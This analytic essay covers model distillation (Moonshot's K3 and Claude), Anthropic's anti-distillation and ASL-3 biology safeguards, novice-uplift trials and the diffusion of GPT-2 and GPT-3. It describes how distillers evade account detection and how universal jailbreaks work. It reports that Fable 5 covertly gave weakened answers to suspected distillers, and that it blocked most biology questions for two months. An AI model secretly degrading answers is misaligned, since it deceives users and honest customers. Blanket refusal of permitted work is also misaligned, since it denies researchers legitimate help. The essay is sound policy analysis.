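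Xian left out the three days in June before Fable 5 was shut down on 12 June. Anyone who saved its answers then still had 34 days after the shutdown to use them before K3 came out. At the average rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, a distiller could have collected about two million exchanges in those three days and nearly ten million more in the first half of July.

The argument about 15 days also works only if a distiller has to train the whole model on the teacher's answers. But a developer can do the long first stage of training on ordinary text and add the teacher's answers near the end. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. A company can't train a model of that size from scratch in five weeks, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable 5 existed. The accusation only makes sense if it concerns the last stage, a possibility that Xian's post doesn't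 rule out.

The positive evidence is also thin. The AI Daily Brief mentions that K3 once identified itself as Claude when asked about the weather in New York. Training on Claude's answers could cause this, but so could the many Claude conversations that people have posted online. Even if K3 was trained on Claude's answers, they might have come from an older Claude model. The three agencies wrote in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Two days later, the overview of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos model, without naming the developer there. So it seems likely that somebody collected Fable 5's answers, and fairly likely that it was Moonshot, but this doesn't show how much the answers improved K3.

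Some of the answers distillers received when they queried Fable 5 in June may have been deliberately weakened or written by the older Opus 4.8. Willison reported that Anthropic had built Fable 5 to recognise requests related to developing frontier language models and to give less effective help without telling the user. WinBuzzer (2026) described the same feature as a way of altering answers to suspected distillers. After protests, Anthropic announced on 11 June that it would visibly pass such requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

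### How much distillation explains

K3 came close to the best American models. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.7 for Opus 4.8. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Fable 5 by 42% to 35% on a test of long programming tasks.

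A score above the teacher's doesn't prove that K3's abilities are Moonshot's own. Interconnects notes that a student can surpass its teacher, as when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a period, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus well. But some of K3's strengths can't have come from distillation, because they depend on the model's design, and Claude's written answers don't contain instructions for building it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 has 896 specialised sub-networks and uses 16 of them for each token, and that Moonshot says the new design gets 2.5 times as much out of the same computing power.

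A more general doubt concerns how developers now train their models. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, explains that most of the large recent gains come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever worked. The attempts have to be the student's own, so a teacher's answers are no use at this stage. They help earlier, by getting the student to the point where it solves some problems and has successes to reinforce. In the author's view Chinese developers distil because it is cheaper than paying experts to write out solutions, and they could hire experts at home if they lost access to Claude. (Zyphra distils other models as well, so the author isn't a disinterested party.)

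DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 has evidence for both sides. DeepSeek trained one model by reinforcement learning alone, without any teacher's reasoning, and it learned to reason well, although its writing was hard to read. DeepSeek also compared both methods on an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights. A copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 47% on a difficult American mathematics contest, while a copy trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1 scored 72.6%. So for a student much weaker than its teacher, distillation can work better than reinforcement learning. A student already near its teacher's level, as K3 apparently was, has less to gain.

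Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude were over four times as many as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1. Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an American open model, used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training. By the same standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have had a negligible effect. But DeepSeek's R1 examples included the model's full reasoning, whereas Claude's customers don't see its full reasoning. Quantity is also a poor guide to how much a student model gains, because researchers have often found that training on a good teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student worse.

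Imitation and reinforcement learning are also less distinct than the blog post implies. Reinforcement learning requires practice problems and a way to grade the attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and some distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. A student model trained this way produces its own attempts, but Claude partly determines which ones are rewarded.

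Distillation probably saved these companies time and money, and may have given them some abilities they hadn't yet learned to train for themselves. The agencies' description of it as the core of Chinese AI development seems too strong. Anthropic has a policy reason as well as a commercial one to emphasise distillation. It supports American controls on chip exports, and argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because that progress is built partly on distillation.

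### What passes to the student

In 2023 researchers at Berkeley tested how far imitation could go and came away unimpressed. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes how they trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the results thought about 70% of the students' answers were as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the students had hardly improved unless the training examples closely resembled the test. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without much of its knowledge. (Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, later led OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss.)

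Those student models had at most 13 billion weights, and the answers they learned from contained little reasoning. Current students are far larger and start with much more knowledge, so the teacher's answers only have to train them to use it. DeepSeek's later result with the Qwen model suggests that the 2023 conclusion no longer holds, at least for mathematics. It may still hold for obscure facts, which a student can learn only from answers that mention them.

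Students can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made a model favour owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency to give harmful advice spread the same way. Filtering the data couldn't prevent this, because no individual list contained anything suspicious.

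The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. Claude and Kimi presumably have different base models, so hidden transfer between them is unlikely to have been significant. It is a bigger concern for a company that distils its own models, or for anyone who trains one copy of K3 on the outputs of another.

The risk of misuse depends more on whether the distilled model inherits the teacher's refusals. Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. Kratsios's April White House memo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), made the stronger claim that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove safety measures.

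But the student often has no safeguards to strip out. It learns to refuse only if its training examples contain refusals, and a company that wants programming ability will collect programming answers and discard any requests that Claude declined. Claude's classifiers run on separate systems, so the student can't inherit them. If the examples contain cautious answers, the student can pick up some of that caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students produced less toxic text after training on ChatGPT's outputs.

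Training a model to copy another model's refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make three small open-weight models safer by training them on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to jailbreak prompts in many languages. Jailbreaks then succeeded more often against all three, in one case by 16.6 percentage points. The models had already learned to refuse, and the new training apparently disrupted this. A distilled model's safeguards therefore depend mostly on what its own developer adds afterwards. By October Anthropic was making this more modest point in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), complaining that rivals had released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

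A model's refusals don't fully prevent others from using its answers to train a more dangerous model. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in January 2026 that training on a guarded model's harmless answers can increase an open-weight model's harmful abilities.

### Why withdrawing the teacher comes too late

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, but this did not affect models already trained on Claude's answers, or any answers people had saved. Deleting the answers after training wouldn't help, because the trained model's weights would stay the same.

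Withdrawing a model does stop further collection from it. Distillers could not collect Fable 5's answers from 13 to 30 June, although Opus 4.8 was still available. Withdrawal has more effect on companies that pass their own customers' requests to Claude, because their services rely on Claude to handle each request and fail or get worse without it.

Publishing the student's weights makes it easier to distill in turn. With K3's weights, anyone can compute the probability of every token in its vocabulary of about 160,000, so they can use Hinton's original method, which Claude's API doesn't allow. They also don't need an account that someone could ban. If K3 did learn something from Fable 5, other developers can now learn it from K3 more efficiently than Moonshot could have learned it from Claude.

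### Making the answers harder to collect and use

Anthropic cannot recall answers it has already sent, so its countermeasures target distillers while they are still collecting answers. The first set, which Anthropic described in February, focused mainly on detection, using classifiers to recognise distillers' prompts and other tools to spot groups of accounts acting together. Anthropic also shared its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers, and tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers had exploited most.

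A single prompt is rarely enough to identify a distiller. In one example, the user asks for data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, a request many honest analysts might make. Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. It therefore has to release many answers before it has enough evidence to block the rest.

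In October Anthropic reported much better results from restricting access to Claude's reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic based this estimate on "early evidence".

This is a large improvement if it lasts, because worked reasoning seems to be what distillers most want. But Anthropic can count only the distillers it knows about, so part of the fall could come from some of them moving to accounts it hasn't found. The range is also wide: for an operation the size of Alibaba's, with 151 million exchanges, a 99% reduction would leave the equivalent of 1.5 million, while a 90% reduction would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three developers in the February disclosure collected in total.

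A developer can also give suspected distillers worse answers instead of blocking them. The three American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that training on those responses brings less benefit. Unlike a ban, this does not immediately alert distillers that they need to open another account. Anthropic had apologised in June for doing roughly the same thing. Classifiers sometimes flag honest customers, who would then get worse answers with no way of knowing. The method may not work for long either, since the agencies report that distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such defences. This is easy for programming, where the distiller can run the code.

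The newsletter Interconnects argued that probably no one can fully prevent distillation while the best models are available through an API. A company that considered the risk extreme could offer its model only inside its own products, though the newsletter predicted that no leading developer would give up its API soon. Users could still copy answers from those products, but more slowly.

### What a developer could measure first

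Before releasing a hosted model, a developer could try distilling it. The test would resemble OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, except that the developer would collect training data by querying the new model as a customer would, with the safeguards on. It would train the best available open-weight model on, say, 100,000 answers, then a million, then ten million, and measure the dangerous abilities of each resulting model. It would also need to repeat the training with the same number of answers from models already on the market, because only the difference in dangerous abilities would be due to the new release.

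The result would be most useful alongside a test of detection. A second team could run a mock campaign through many small accounts, without warning the staff who look for distillers, and record how many answers it collected before they stopped it. If a student model gains a dangerous ability after two million answers, the developer has a reasonable margin when its staff usually end campaigns at 200,000. A response as slow as Anthropic's to MiniMax, which collected over 13 million answers, would come too late.

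Like OpenAI's tests, this would give only a lower bound on the danger. A real distiller might choose better questions or add reinforcement learning. It can also keep the answers and use them next year to train a stronger open-weight model than any the developer could have tested.

Before launch, developers could at least check how much hidden reasoning a user can get Claude or a similar model to reconstruct, and fix the worst leaks. They could also measure how often a planned countermeasure gives honest customers bad answers. Anthropic did not change the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 until two days after release, when users had already found it in the documentation.

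## Hazardous knowledge already in a user's hands: the biology safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Improving a student model by distillation takes thousands or millions of answers, but a person who wants to make a weapon may need far fewer, and can use them without training anything. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model, because it couldn't rule out from its tests that Opus 4 would significantly help people to make biological weapons.

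### Why Anthropic acted before it was sure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for severe risks, sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. In 2025, one threshold was the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had released all its models before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, which relied largely on training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

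Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 reached the threshold. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it to need only ASL-2 protections. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the work of making a weapon, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved less, and Anthropic kept it under ASL-2.

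As Anthropic describes its policy, a model needs the stronger protections unless the company has determined that it is well below the threshold. This takes longer to determine as models get closer to a threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and said it might return to ASL-2 if the extra protections turned out to be unnecessary. It also wanted practice at running them before a model definitely needed them.

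Too few safeguards on Opus 4 would have been a harder mistake to undo than too many. If Anthropic had released the model under ASL-2 and later found it dangerous, it could have added the missing safeguards, but users would have kept whatever they had already obtained. Unnecessary safeguards would have used some computing power and annoyed some biologists until Anthropic turned them off. This seems a good reason to start with strict safeguards on a hosted model, even when the evidence of danger is inconclusive. Other developers evidently agreed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

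### What the safeguards could stop

Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists about how an AI model might contribute to an attack. The specialists thought most of the danger lay in help with long, failure-prone processes that would require a user to return to the model repeatedly. Anthropic therefore did not design the ASL-3 safeguards to keep every dangerous fact from users. For example, it said the safeguards might block the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, but were not designed for that purpose.

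Anthropic designed the safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on question after question without degrading the model's answers. A jailbreak that works only once is of limited use to somebody who needs help for months, and some jailbreaks make the answers so much worse that they are hardly useful.

The first defence was a set of real-time classifiers. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of three kinds of use: forbidden, clearly harmless, and acceptable but close to the dangerous subject. It generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions for legitimate work.

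A second group of monitors examined conversations afterwards. They could be more accurate than the live classifiers because they didn't have to work in real time, but they might identify a dangerous answer only after the user had read it. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It planned to respond to each jailbreak it learned of by generating many variations and training the classifiers to recognise them, which would take days to weeks.

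ASL-3 also included more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would have to copy them slowly or cause a suspicious burst of traffic. No comparable defence exists for the model's answers, because a long conversation about laboratory work takes up less space than a photograph and travels over the same connection as other users' conversations.

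### Knowledge that expires and knowledge that lasts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. It distinguished several kinds by what the information consists of. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known possibilities is the dangerous one.

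A conversation with a model can involve all of these. A user might ask for a procedure, a general approach, or an opinion on which of several published approaches is most likely to work. Anthropic took the attention hazard seriously enough to leave the details of its threat models out of its ASL-3 report, saying it didn't want to make misuse attempts more likely.

Bostrom's categories do not include how long information stays dangerous, which matters a great deal once a developer has lost control of it. Knowledge of a software flaw becomes less useful as people install the fix, and a stolen password works only until its owner changes it. In both cases the people at risk can make the knowledge useless, if someone tells them about the problem.

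Laboratory methods mostly don't become obsolete, because nobody can change the biology they depend on. Some related knowledge does become obsolete. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and they can close a gap in the screening once they learn of it. A vaccine can also make a particular disease less useful as a weapon, but developing and distributing one takes much longer than fixing a program. Practical skill may last longest, because a person who has learned to keep cells alive in a dish, with or without a model's help, can do it again and teach somebody else.

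The specialists' view of the danger suggests that switching off the model can still help against biological misuse. If a weapons project needs months of advice, a ban in the second week removes most of the help. The user keeps the answers from those two weeks but can't ask why the next experiment failed. Anthropic listed how long a person would need access, and how many people might try, among its main uncertainties. Monitoring and bans will usually come too late if a few days are enough, but they could work fairly well if it takes months and the user can't open another account or move to an equally good model.

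Bostrom's definition also covers only true information, but some of what a model tells a user is false. A wrong instruction in a dangerous procedure may protect the public, especially from novices, who are less likely to notice the mistake.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test how much a model's help adds to what people can find for themselves. The largest public trial is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured their abilities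 more than their safeguards.

The participants came to a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make is a common tool in gene therapy and causes no known disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

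The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the groups differed by one person. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended regularly. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the four later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them.

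Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

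The low completion rates are the trial's main weakness. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the models didn't help. It is still somewhat reassuring that about 19 out of 20 people failed even with the best models of the day and no classifiers.

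The participants' experiences help explain why. Models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to the model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them increasingly believed a model would have helped.

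Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using models and at most 156 hours in the laboratory, whereas a determined group could take years. They also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only near the end. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything suspicious. They also did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, so even the few who finished did not show they could carry out a whole project.

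An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had complete beginners attempt a complex procedure with either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. It was too small to produce statistically significant results.

### Better results on paper than at the bench

Novices gain much more from models when the task involves no physical lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. (This is not the Zhang who wrote about profiles of attackers.) Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had scores from experts using the internet on four of the task sets, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

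The laboratory trial shows why a score like this doesn't measure danger, since a person can choose the right answer about a failed experiment and still contaminate the next one. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices were evidently not getting, or not accepting, the best help available. If so, uplift could rise with practice or a better interface, even without a new model.

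Neither study provides much evidence about skilled users. Developers have run private tests with such users, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes several. Most used a version of the model with its trained refusals largely removed. Biology experts explored weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, no better than a textbook, to 4, comparable to one of the world's leading specialists. No expert gave it a 4, and the median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

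In another exercise, this one defensive, five biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise between the two groups, and Anthropic agreed.

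This is more worrying than the trial with novices, though the evidence is weaker. Only five teams took part, there were no comparison teams working without the model, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The participants were biologists with doctorates, so the exercise doesn't show that an undergraduate could have done as well. Mythos 5.1 still made serious errors, including quantities that turned out to be guesses, and users who knew how to challenge it were more likely to catch them. An expert may therefore gain more from the same model than a novice does, although people usually fear the opposite.

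No public study has yet tested skilled users working with a late-2026 model in a real laboratory. Until one does, estimates of the danger from current models will depend on combining a laboratory trial of old models with planning exercises that used new ones.

### The thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which is close to the 2025 threshold, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing new weapons could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

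Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, though it admits that it's hard to be certain. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, compared with an average of about 22% for human experts. Anthropic says its safeguards make the catastrophic risk low, but "still not negligible".

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, again with some uncertainty, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment.

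The wording of CB-2 had changed before then. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the new one focuses on whether the model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. What Anthropic said about Mythos 5 in June might have been hard to reconcile with the older wording.

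Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In its main exercise, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed their task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in advance. METR made a similar complaint earlier about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss.

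Anthropic's safeguards have become broader as its confidence has fallen. It launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, because a skilled attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In August it reduced the blocks by about 85% but continued to bar sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model had refused most of biologists' questions for two months. This disrupted their work, though Anthropic could end the disruption by changing some settings.

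Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Checking who the user is avoids some of the difficulty of judging intent from a question. But a dishonest employee at an approved laboratory could still leak the answers.

### Two cases in which the bans came afterwards

In 2025 a hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations' networks and steal personal data. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reports that the hacker had Claude search for targets, collect login details, advise on which data to take and write alarming ransom notes. Some demands were for six-figure sums. Anthropic discovered the crimes, banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities. It then built a screening tool and a quicker way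 to detect similar cases.

The ban stopped the hacker from using those accounts for further attacks, but Anthropic could not get the stolen data back, whether or not a victim paid. The victims could make some of it useless by changing passwords and closing the gaps in their networks. They could not do the same for personal details such as dates of birth, which the hacker could still publish or sell.

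The other case is closer to the worry behind ASL-3. Anthropic's misuse report of 10 September 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes five cases in which users got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a disease-causing organism new or stronger abilities. The distillation case was the only one in the misuse report that involved a Fable or Mythos model. The rest involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

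It is unclear whether any of these users wanted to make a weapon. Work of this kind can also serve medicine or defence, and Anthropic claimed only that it could support weapons development. But the users seem to have been trained scientists. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* calls them researchers who were using Claude for advanced biology. That would have made them better able to benefit from a model than the novices in the laboratory trial.

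Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts and strengthened its safeguards. This cut off Claude's help, at least for a time. The investigation may also have given the authorities names or leads, which could matter more than the bans. But the researchers kept any answers they had received. They had also got into a service they weren't supposed to have access to, so losing one account might not keep them out for long.

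The extortion case had victims who could report it, but biological research may show no outward sign for years. Anthropic can count only the cases its monitors noticed, so five cases in about eight months is a minimum.

### Whether the information was public anyway

The usual objection to these safeguards is that the information is already public, much of it in textbooks, scientific papers and laboratory videos. A ban on asking Claude about virology would leave those sources available while stopping students and vaccine researchers from getting its help. Anthropic partly accepts this objection, since it did not design the ASL-3 safeguards to withhold single, commonly available facts.

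Bostrom replies that drawing attention to published information can still add danger, because an attacker otherwise has to find it among countless other possibilities and recognise its importance. A model that picks out the most promising approach from a thousand papers may save the attacker most of the work without revealing anything secret. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at secrecy can backfire by signalling that there is something worth finding. Fable 5 at first blocked nearly all of biology, which at least revealed little about what Anthropic feared most.

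The more common reply is that people who fail at laboratory work usually lack guidance more than facts. A model can suggest what to change based on a photograph of a failed experiment, while a paper only describes the experiment that worked. This is also why Anthropic concentrated on long series of questions.

Hong and colleagues tested almost exactly this disagreement. Both of their groups had the public internet, but only one could also question an AI model. The model helped people get started and progress further, but did not measurably help them finish. The objection therefore holds up fairly well for novices using models from mid-2025.

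It looks weaker for trained people with current models, though it doesn't fail completely. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the graders thought the teams had done about three weeks' work in two days. They said only that the work would have taken longer without the model, and a patient, well-funded group can wait three weeks. The time saved would matter more if a project needed dozens of such steps, or if the group had to try many ideas before one worked.

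The answer also depends on how many people are trying. Suppose a thousand people attempt something dangerous and 1% of them would succeed unaided. If a model made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be 14 successes instead of ten. Each person's chance would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, but four more successes would be serious if each could kill thousands. If only five people are trying, the same uplift will probably make no difference. Intelligence agencies may have some idea how many people are trying, but laboratory trials can't measure this.

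## Showing that it can be done: GPT-2, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview

A rival can benefit from just learning that a new model works, even without access to its weights or any of its answers. Bostrom would class this as an idea hazard. OpenAI's GPT-2 and o1 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are useful examples because in each case the developer publicly demonstrated an ability while withholding the model or much of the method.

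### What an announcement gives away

Suppose a company could spend $50 million trying to build a certain kind of model, and would earn $200 million if it succeeded. Its managers put the chance of success at 20%. The expected earnings are $40 million, less than the cost, so they turn the project down. A few months later a competitor demonstrates such a model. Nobody at the company has learned any more about how to build one, but the managers now put the chance at 60%. That raises the expected earnings to $120 million, and they approve the project.

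The news also makes it easier to raise money and hire people, because investors and engineers have heard it too. And it may show which approach works. If the competitor mentions that its model is an ordinary one made much larger, the company can drop the other approaches it was considering.

Rivals can also catch up in ways that don't depend on a demonstration, and several of these usually operate at once.

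| How a rival catches up | What it takes from the first developer | If the first developer had kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation after a demonstration | Knowledge that the goal is reachable | The rival starts later, or never |
| Published methods | Instructions, code or data | The rival has to work out the method |
| Distillation | The model's answers | The rival can still collect answers if it has access |
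| Parallel discovery | Nothing | The rival arrives at about the same time |

Imitation and parallel discovery are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases outsiders see only a similar model appearing some months after the first.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. It was trained on text from 8 million web pages and could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it kept back the full model, the training code and the data, and published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. The company expected that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first,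 and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Between releases, outside researchers studied how convincing the model's text was, how well software could detect it and how extremists might use the model.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. But none of them had published a model the size of the full GPT-2, and some had chosen staged releases of their own.

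Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 before the final stage of OpenAI's release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, provided by Google, and on most tests the copy predicted text about as well as the original. The students rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Because they relied heavily on published methods, their success doesn't show how far they would have got knowing only that such a model could be built.

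When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it couldn't know of every threat. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model seemed to add little. OpenAI also acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate a language model without any release. Other developers had already published larger language models.

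OpenAI withheld GPT-2's full weights for nine months after announcing what the model could do. Withholding them made sense if the main worry was spammers, who could use a finished model but couldn't train one. It did little about capable rivals, who could work from the paper. To slow them down, OpenAI would have had to delay the announcement.

Outsiders were divided at the time. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need examples of how to handle risky research, and somebody had to create them.

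### GPT-3, where the idea was the missing piece

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was far more expensive to copy. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, only seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. But outside researchers had to wait 23 months after the paper for access to the weights of an equally good model, Meta's OPT-175B, and they still had to apply for it.

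Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its copy. Computing power was the largest obstacle for most would-be imitators, followed by expertise. DeepMind and Google had plenty of both, but in Cottier's view they were held back because they had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. He thought publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than anything else, including donated computing and open-source training tools.

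A demonstration therefore seems to help most when a rival lacks only the conviction that the project is worthwhile. The students who copied GPT-2, by contrast, knew exactly what they wanted to build but needed code and free computing.

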